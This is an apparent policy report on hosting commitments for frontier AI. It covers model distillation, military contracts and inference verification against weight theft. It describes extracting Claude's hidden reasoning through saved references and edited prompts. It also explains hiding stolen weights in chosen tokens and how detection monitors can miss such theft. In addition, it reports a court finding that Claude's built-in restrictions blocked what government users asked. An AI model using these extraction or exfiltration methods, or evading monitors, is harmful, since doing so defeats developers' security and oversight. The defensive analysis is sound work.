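The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provides some independent evidence. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models, tested with their external safeguards switched off, did so on an average of 20 of the 41.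 In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at hacking despite strong general scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain little of that skill. This is plausible, but Moonshot may instead have worked less on hacking.

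According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5. Moonshot could have developed the skill itself, copied it from another company's model, or gained it indirectly by improving the model's general reasoning.

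The Decoder reports that the US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Anthropic mentions Fable in only one of its September distillation cases, the one involving Zhipu. Measuring how much copying contributes would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the accused companies can do that with their own models. Copying probably saves a competent developer time and money, since Alibaba went to such trouble to do it, but the public evidence doesn't show that such a developer would fail without it.

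Copying a model through its answers transfers its skills more readily than its refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test, and CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

### Countermeasures and their cost to ordinary customers

Hosts can hide the reasoning that copiers most want. Claude's customers now see a summary of its reasoning and a coded reference, which the host uses to find the full reasoning when the conversation continues. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into the full text in new conversations. Another developer tried more than 12,000 different requests to extract the reasoning, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

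With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions and messages that come before Claude's reasoning, because attackers often edit them to make Claude reveal that reasoning. But developers also edit conversations for honest reasons, such as shortening a long one to save money. Developers who see only a summary of the reasoning might also miss why their program went wrong.

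Other defences look for patterns in how answers are collected. Anthropic's classifiers search for attempts to extract reasoning and for coordinated accounts, and its investigators try to link those accounts to one organisation before banning them together. A researcher who tests a model by asking it thousands of similar questions could look much like someone trying to copy it. Anthropic has also tightened checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters had exploited the programmes meant for them.

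The US government briefly imposed much broader export controls on Mythos and Fable, lifting them at the end of June. Uren thinks these controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively kept everyone from using the models. He expects milder measures to achieve little, because resellers earn money from ordinary customers and can sell the saved conversations as a by-product.

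He is more hopeful about penalties for named companies, such as Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York. But in June, Washington held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies to a trade blacklist to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. The courts offer hosts little help either. According to VentureBeat, copyright may not protect a model's answers, and a host would struggle to enforce its contract against a foreign company using false accounts.

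### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Copying matters more when the student's weights become public, because people who never dealt with the original host can then use what the student learned. To measure how soon this happens, researchers usually take an open-weight model's score and find the first closed model that reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of the research institute Epoch AI's index that is limited to hacking and related skills.

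Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from METR, which measures length by how long the tasks take people. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the American government's estimate. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, used 70 short exercises and several simulated networks.

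| Measurement | Skill and model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December | General ability, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, since January | General ability, average of the best open-weight models | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI, April | General ability, DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
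| AISI, July | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they were made on different dates. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. His figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

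The measured lag also depends on the test. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen, so public scores may overstate what open-weight models can do. Raschka also compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public could use, and AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

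Some analysts think the gap has nearly closed. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the belief in a lag of six to eight months. In one ranking, only two American models were ahead of it. But a model can rank high and still lag behind the leaders, as Raschka's figure of 95 days for Kimi K3's lag suggests.

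Among weapons-related skills, hacking has the best measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short hacking exercises and a seven-month-old one on a simulated company network. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. An attempt on the network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which didn't get as far. The simulated network had no defenders, so success there wouldn't guarantee success against a well-protected company.

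The December result for Kimi K3.1 Pro is more worrying for hosts. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June to a restricted group of customers, and by November anyone could download a model that did about as well on AISI's three networks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July but that the skills available to everyone had increased.

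These results can't be applied to biology or missile design, and AISI warns against applying its July findings to other skills. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. A drone designer might care more about that sort of skill than about a general score.

### Military users with their own copies

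ChatBIT, the US Army's tuning project and the Chinese purchasing notices show that armed forces were interested in open-weight models well before the models became this good. None of these is evidence that soldiers have used such a model in operations.

Some users with military connections still choose a hosted service when they could run the weights themselves. The probable Chinese military user in the Chengdu surveillance case used Moonshot's service, and the operator handling Russian defence data used DeepSeek's. Running a large model takes chips and skilled staff, which users of a hosted service don't have to provide. But both users' data allegedly ended up with Anthropic, which gives similar users a good reason to run their own copies in future.

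### How long a hosting commitment restrains anyone

Suppose a hosted model acquires a dangerous skill in January and open-weight models trail by five months. From June, a customer whom every host has refused can download a model with that skill. If the customer needs another two months to obtain chips and get the model working, hosting has delayed them by seven months, though a customer with a resold account may not have waited at all.

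By then the hosts will have better models, so a customer they refused will still be behind. How much this matters depends on what the customer wants to do. An extortion group only needs a tool good enough to break into poorly defended companies, even if better ones exist. But an army facing another army may be at a serious disadvantage if its models are five months behind.

A lag of a few months also represents a larger gap in capability when models improve quickly. Mozilla's figures imply that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, they can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks nearly 2.8 times as long. But Mozilla also found that open-weight models were improving faster, doubling their task length every 3.9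 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, though trends fitted to so few models may not last that long.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the best hosted models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Five months may be enough to fix a lot of software. That helps much less against a new pathogen or missile, because a vaccine or an air-defence system can take years to develop and produce.

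The lag depends heavily on whether leading developers publish their weights. By Raschka's figures, the lag on 3 December was 93 days, but it would have been 177 if Chinese companies had published no open-weight models. An agreement that required both Chinese and American developers to withhold their weights might lengthen it further, at least until developers elsewhere caught up. However, people have already downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an agreement signed now could restrict only abilities beyond that model's.

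The United States has so far not restricted open-weight models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, while a major American developer returned to publishing them. The White House's voluntary cyber-risk reviews cover some closed models but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Under these conditions, a host that signed a commitment would accept restrictions that a rival could avoid by publishing its model.

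Limits on advanced chips might lengthen the lag, since developers need the chips to train their own models and, as Anthropic argues, to use copied answers on a large scale. Offering a model only to vetted customers should also help, because it leaves fewer accounts through which to copy the model. But an open-weight model took about five months to match Mythos 5, roughly the same as the lag behind models on general sale, so the extra restriction may have gained little time in that case. Theft of a model's weights could end the lag at once.

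States can easily spend more than five months negotiating a treaty. If the treaty listed particular models, open-weight equivalents of most of them might exist before it came into force. It would instead have to cover each new model above an agreed level of ability from the day its developer finished training it, and inspectors would need to start checking within weeks.

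## Military and intelligence customers

An army that wants a better model than the open-weight ones will usually have to buy access from a host, as the US armed forces already do. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026), *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes contract papers that a news site obtained through a lawsuit, in which the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to automated decisions and "warfighting". A host can ban freelancers it finds building a drone swarm and report them to the authorities, but it may be unable to see what its own country's defence ministry is doing with a model, and it has no higher authority to report the ministry to.

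### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

On 28 February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the US Department of War's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines. The department may not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

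OpenAI says several protections support these limits. The models run only in the cloud, so the department gets no copy to install on a drone or other "edge" device. OpenAI runs the safeguards itself, including classifiers that it can update, and doesn't supply a version without safety training. Its engineers with security clearances help the department use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", a phrase the company does not define. OpenAI can also terminate the contract if the department breaks it.

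The contract allows "all lawful purposes", and its exceptions are narrower than the red lines. The red line on weapons is unconditional, but the contract forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause doesn't restrict it. OpenAI says later changes in law or policy wouldn't matter, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. But the published wording gives a date for only one directive, on testing autonomous systems, and not for the other policies that determine when a human must be in control, so the department's lawyers could argue that later versions of those policies apply.

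OpenAI amended the surveillance terms within days. The original text ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Wording added on 2 March prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The department also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement to use the service. The ban still depends on intent, and intent is hard to establish from a log.

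These terms would do little to reassure a rival state. Apart from the clause on autonomous weapons, they mainly protect Americans from their own government. Planning an air campaign against China, or writing software for the missiles used in it, could be a lawful purpose.

Termination is also a weak remedy, because OpenAI would first have to discover a breach and then decide whether to cut off its own country's armed forces, possibly during a war. The company says it doesn't expect the department to break the terms.

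Outsiders can't be sure what the contracts say. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a heavily redacted version of OpenAI's earlier contract that asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it had the phrase removed before signing. But the journalists had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents they received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI may well be right, but a foreign inspector would have to settle such a question without the unredacted text, when even the government's own lawyer could not answer it straight away.

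### Whether cloud-only hosting rules out autonomous weapons

OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on the device. This argument has some merit, since a drone that depends on a distant data centre is useless if the enemy jams its radio link, and even a working link adds delay.

Suppose a drone flying at 30 metres per second sends a picture to a data centre through a satellite 36,000 kilometres up. The picture and the answer each travel up to the satellite and back down, a total of about 144,000 kilometres. At the speed of light, 300,000 kilometres per second, that takes 0.48 seconds. If the model needs another two seconds to answer, the drone will have flown about 74 metres before the instruction arrives, much too late to steer it into a moving car.

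A hosted model is still quick enough to choose which car a drone attacks, and a lower satellite or a nearby radio relay would shorten the delay. A small program on the drone could then do the steering, as simple seekers have done in missiles for decades. If nobody had to approve the choice, the weapon would be autonomous even though the large model never left the data centre. Keeping the model there would not prevent such a use, though OpenAI's classifiers or its contract might.

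Developers can also use a hosted model to build a weapon that later works without it, as the Russian drone team tried to do with Claude. Once the software is on the drone, it no longer matters where the model that wrote it runs. The contract's ban on "independently" directing weapons doesn't obviously cover writing software for them.

Most military uses don't need a model on a weapon. Staff officers can use one in a data centre to summarise intelligence, compare plans, rank targets or work out which units need fuel. Palantir's Maven system, for example, combines intelligence from many sources and helps its users identify targets. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that "warfighters" using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's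 Grok faster. Fox News reports that the US military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in the Iran conflict, with humans making the final decisions.

Cloud-only hosting prevents one kind of autonomous weapon, a machine that carries the model and needs no communications link. It barely limits the use of models to choose targets, which matters more for how an army fights. Having a person approve each strike meets the usual definition of human control, but if a model has chosen and ranked the targets and the officer has only a few seconds for each one, the model's output may largely determine the decision.

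### What a developer can see on a classified network

The most detailed public description of a developer's position is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It explains how Anthropic supplied Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security work. Anthropic provided the model to the department or its main contractor, and it ran on partner companies' platforms. After that, Anthropic's only limits on use were contractual. The company could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the tool could not block anything.

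Anthropic hardly counted as a host under the hosting commitment, because the weights had left its control and the customer or the customer's contractors held any logs. It could investigate the American officers who had openly bought access far less closely than the probable Chinese military user in the Chengdu surveillance case, who was using Claude without knowing it.

Most of these facts come from Anthropic's own declarations. Anthropic had a motive to stress how little access it had, because the government had accused it of being able to disable Claude during an operation. But the government produced no evidence against the declarations, and by August it had largely dropped the accusation.

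Trained refusals are one safeguard that still works on a network the developer can't see, because they are part of the model's weights. The department tests each new Claude model before approving it, so it can find out in advance what the model refuses. But a trained refusal depends on what the request says, and a request to rank 12 buildings as targets may look the same whether an officer will review the list or a computer will pass it straight to a drone.

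OpenAI should be able to see more if its arrangement works as described, because it runs the classifiers and has staff with security clearances. It claims this will let it independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. According to a press report cited in the case, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater". Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge, but OpenAI has not published enough detail for others to assess the arrangement. Even if cleared employees found a breach, secrecy law would prevent them from telling the public, let alone a foreign inspector.

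### Anthropic's dispute over two limits

The department accepted Anthropic's limits at first, but in autumn 2025 it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026, the department's version of the usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

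On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits on Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

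Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results:

- On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. She struck down one designation. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
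- On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a security risk, and noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

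Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had said at a hearing in May that she saw no evidence of maliciousness by the company. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

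A court win for Anthropic would not put Claude or its limits back on the department's networks. Lin's ruling left the department free to choose another supplier (Outlook Business, *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*). Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that he expected to finish that month. Yet other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's best model. Lin's order cites news reports from around April that the NSA had begun using Mythos.

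The two rulings also seem to conflict about what a developer can do to a model in use. Lin found that Anthropic could not switch Claude off. The appeals court's majority took seriously Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. That fear makes more sense if he meant trained refusals rather than a remote switch. It would apply even more strongly to OpenAI's arrangement, in which the company keeps running and updating its own classifiers. The department blacklisted Anthropic, which had less technical control, and signed with OpenAI, which says it has more. This suggests that the written limits mattered more to the department than technical control did.

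### What other developers agreed to

Google reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed that the agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "all lawful use", including in classified settings. The article also cited a report that Google would adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Tom's Hardware reports that the contract contains language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes another passage that gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

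| | Anthropic, before the break | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Those in a usage policy written for the department | All lawful purposes | All lawful use |
| Limit on autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | None directed independently where a rule requires human control | Language against use without appropriate human oversight |
| Who controls the safeguards | Anthropic trains the model but can't change it once deployed | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, which reportedly must adjust them on request |
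| What the developer can see | No prompts or risk scores | Unclear, though cleared staff are involved | Not public |

Google told 9to5Google that it remained committed to the principle that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. More than 600 of its employees signed a letter to the chief executive, and Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google couldn't veto how the department used its models. In February, the company left a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Refusing a project is simpler than supervising one because the company doesn't need to see anything on the customer's network.

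By May, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to terms similar to Google's, according to Fortune (2026). The department has also added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work, which already offered Gemini (Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael called relying on one model a mistake and wants several so that the department can always use the best. Having several also weakens every host's bargaining position. If OpenAI terminated its contract, the department could move the work to Google or xAI, just as it moved work away from Anthropic.

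### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A host has more freedom when its military customer is foreign. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft cut off some of the cloud storage and AI services it sold to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that intercepts communications. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts that the unit had reportedly used Microsoft's servers since 2022 to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

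Microsoft did not discover this itself. In May, after an internal review, it said it believed it had kept to its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza. In August, *The Guardian* and the Israeli magazine *+972* published their sources' accounts of the phone calls, and Microsoft began another review.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained how the company investigated. To protect the customer's privacy, Microsoft staff never opened the stored files. They examined the company's own accounts, emails and internal documents, and found evidence that the unit had used Dutch storage and AI services, which supported parts of *The Guardian*'s story. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access.

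The case mostly concerned storage, which is easier to measure than the use of a model. A host can notice thousands of terabytes from its billing records alone. A few thousand requests to rank targets would cost little and would not stand out in those records. A host that had promised not to read the requests would depend even more on a leak to find out about them.

The withdrawal seems to have done the unit little harm. Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. It appears to have taken the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, according to the excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Israeli officials said they had made backups and the army's operations were unharmed. They had reason to play down the loss, but the seven weeks between the article and the cut-off were plenty of time to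 copy files. Moving to another company's AI services might take longer, though the Pentagon's switch from Claude suggests it would take months rather than years.

### The argument over private limits

The American government's best argument is that elected officials should decide, not Amodei. Voters choose the president, and Congress writes the laws that bind the armed forces. The appeals court's majority took this view, writing that the president and the secretary must balance the risks. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that the department also argued that Anthropic's limits were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered both uses.

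Officers also have a practical need to know that a tool will work during an operation. Michael said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. Lin noted that this was an offer to relax the limits and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions. Still, few commanders would want to call a supplier for permission during an attack. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war (MeriTalk).

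Anthropic argued that it knew where its models fail, and that they were not reliable enough to kill people without supervision. An aircraft maker might similarly refuse to certify a plane for a manoeuvre that could break its wings. Anthropic did not claim a right to run military operations. On surveillance, it argued that AI can assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from data the law lets the government collect because legislators had not foreseen such a tool. It also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

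The reliability argument will weaken as models improve, and the department can run its own tests. The surveillance argument seems stronger to me, but only as a case for new law, and Congress had passed no such law when Google signed its agreement.

Berger sees a role for companies here, because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to governments on national security. But he doubts that companies are well placed to judge such questions, and their judgement can change with their owners or their finances.

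If, as the government argues, only the state may limit its own forces' lawful use of AI, a host's usage policy can't reassure a rival state. The state would have to accept the limit itself, in a law or a treaty.

### Foreign customers and the host's own government

Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 with only some lost foreign business and some criticism. Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost sales, and it was also threatened with being forced to supply the model. In its petition for a rehearing, the company warns that American companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Other suppliers have probably noticed, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the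 Pentagon. Publicity exposed the use of Microsoft's servers, so misuse would be harder to find if the industry said less in public.

Berger expects security agencies to avoid relying on private companies, particularly international ones, if cut-offs like the one in the Microsoft case become common. These agencies could turn to a domestic host or run an open-weight model, so the customers that a host can police most easily would be the first to leave.

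American hosts already try to exclude the Chinese army, so under a hosting commitment between the United States and China they would have little trouble refusing it, except for covert users who reach them through resold accounts. China would worry more about the American forces, which these hosts willingly serve under secret contracts. The United States would have the same worry about Chinese hosts, whose regulator can already send officials to question their staff.

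A treaty could legally require hosts to enforce agreed limits on their own country's forces, so that a company refusing a prohibited request would be obeying the law rather than defying the government. It would also need to protect hosts from retaliation and let their staff report violations without breaking secrecy rules. But the government enforcing those protections would be the same one the host was supposed to report, so a rival would still want some way to check for itself.

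## Checking that the weights stay in place and the declared model is running

An inspector with a list of a host's declared servers would still want to know whether anyone was smuggling the weights out of them, and whether the model answering customers was the declared one. Companies share these concerns, since developers don't want their expensive models stolen and customers want the model they are paying for. Researchers have developed several methods for these commercial purposes, and an arms control agreement could use them too.

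### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

A host can close most routes for moving a large file off a server, but it can't stop the server from sending answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied a thief who has taken control of the server and hides the weights in its answers. Where a sentence could continue with either "big" or "large", for example, the thief's software might choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice with an ordinary account would collect the answers and reassemble the weights. Filters that look for long strings of digits or improbable wording would catch a clumsy thief but miss one who used only words the model might well have chosen.

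The host can make the model's choices repeatable. Computers generate "random" numbers from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. If the host records the seed, it can later work out which token the model should have chosen at each point. A thief who hides data in the output has to choose a different token some of the time.

### Recomputing an answer from its seed

Inference verification means checking that an output came from the declared model, run in the declared way. Rinberg and his co-authors propose a scheme in which the host logs every prompt, answer and seed, along with the model version. A verification server, isolated from the one that answers customers, picks log entries at random and recomputes them.

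The verification server reads the logged prompt and answer in a single pass, without generating the answer again. This gives the model's scores for the next token at every position. A server can typically read text three to five times as fast as it can generate it, at least in short conversations, so checking an answer takes much less server time than producing it.

The server then uses the seed to reconstruct each choice. In one common method, the Gumbel-Max trick, the software picks the token *i* with the largest value of *z*ᵢ/*T* + *g*ᵢ. As in the surveying company's example, *z*ᵢ is the model's score for the token and *T* is the temperature. The term *g*ᵢ is a random number generated from the seed. Over many seeds, this method picks each token with the same probability as the sampling formula in that example does.

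Even when a server runs the declared model, its output will not always match the recomputation. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one the model picks. When the researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, about 5% of the positions in the answers led to more than one next token. The figure was 0.2% for a Llama model running on their own equipment.

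The verification server therefore scores each token by how easily rounding could explain it. For a logged token that trails the seed's choice by a gap of Δ, the version of the score in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) is ln Φ(−Δ/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the assumed size of the rounding noise. A token that matches the seed's choice scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. With σ set to 1, the score drops below −5 once the gap exceeds about 3.5.

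Tokens above a chosen threshold count as safe. The server labels a token below it "suspicious" if it was among the model's top few choices before the random numbers were applied, and "dangerous" otherwise. These labels limit how much a thief can send. A free choice from the model's whole vocabulary can carry about 16 bits, while a choice among eight tokens carries at most 3 bits (log₂ 8). In most positions only one token is safe, so choosing it carries no information.

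Rinberg and his co-authors tested the scheme on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the scheme left less than 0.5% of the output's capacity for hidden data, which would slow a thief by a factor of more than 200. This estimate favors the thief because it assumes perfect use of every token the server would accept. But the researchers used ordinary prompts, and they acknowledge that a thief might find others that produce more near-ties. The models were also much smaller than the ones a treaty would cover.

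The scheme works only if the verification server can be trusted, the log is complete, and the thief cannot influence the seeds or predict which entries the server will check. A host that keeps no record for some customers would have to check the model's answers to them before deleting those answers.

### How long the theft would take

The time needed to steal a model through its answers is:

days = model size / (daily traffic × usable fraction)

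The paper gives the example of a 1-terabyte model on a host that sends "1000Gb" of traffic a day, and says the scheme extends the time needed to steal the model from about one day to more than 200. "Gb" almost certainly stands for gigabytes here, since another part of the paper assumes a terabyte of text a day and the figures work only in gigabytes: 1,000 / 1,000 = 1 day without the scheme, and 1,000 / (1,000 × 0.005) = 200 days with it. The abbreviation normally means gigabits, which are an eighth the size. At 1,000 gigabits, or 125 gigabytes, a day, the theft would take 1,000 / 125 = 8 days without the scheme and 1,000 / (125 × 0.005) = 1,600 days with it.

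Both times are too short, because text carries data inefficiently. If a token averages four characters, it takes up 32 bits of traffic but can hide at most about 16 bits of stolen data. A terabyte of answers can therefore hide at most about half a terabyte of the weights, which doubles the times to two days and 400 days. The scheme still slows the thief by a factor of 200.

On the paper's simpler assumptions, other cases look like this:

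| Model file | Daily traffic | Days without the scheme | Days with 0.5% usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 1 terabyte | 1 | 200 |
| 5 terabytes | 1 terabyte | 5 | 1,000 |
| 1 terabyte | 10 terabytes | 0.1 | 20 |
| 250 gigabytes | 1 terabyte | 0.25 | 50 |

The last row assumes the thief compresses a 1-terabyte model before sending it, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Open-weight models have recently trailed hosted ones by around five months, so by the end of a 200-day theft, the thief could probably have downloaded a comparable model. A theft that takes 20 or 50 days would still be well worthwhile.

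The paper also gives two different false-positive rates. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times lower. At the first rate, an honest 500-token answer would produce up to five false flags. At the second, there would be one false flag in every 20 such answers. The paper's graphs show the rate in per cent, so the lower figure is more likely. Even at that rate, a host sending a terabyte of text a day, or about 250 billion tokens, would get 25 million false flags a day if it checked everything, too many to investigate one by one.

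### Continuous detection

Rinberg and his co-authors left hosts to decide how to combine the scores. In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez and her co-authors tried the obvious rule of raising the alarm at the first dangerous token. Within 250 answers, this rule raised a false alarm on at least 98% of honest runs for every model they tested. It also never caught a thief who didn't know the seed, because that thief used only tokens the model ranked highly. Rinberg and his co-authors had not recommended this use of their labels, so the result is mainly a warning to hosts.

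It also helps to settle the false-positive rate. For a small Llama model, 98.4% of honest runs set off the alarm, which implies that about four in every 250 answers contained a dangerous token. If each of those answers contained just one, the rate was about one token in 13,000, which is much closer to 0.01% than to 1%. This is only a rough check because the two papers used different settings.

The new method combines weak evidence from many answers. Suppose at most 10% of honest answers contain a mismatch too wide to be a near-tie. The monitor starts with evidence of 1 and, after each answer, multiplies it by 1 + λ(*A* − 0.1). *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is a stake the monitor sets before seeing the answer. With a stake of 2, an answer with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 2.8 and one without multiplies it by 0.8. For an honest server, the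 average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the evidence doesn't tend to grow. If a thief raised the share of answers with mismatches to 50%, the evidence would typically pass 200 after about 13 answers.

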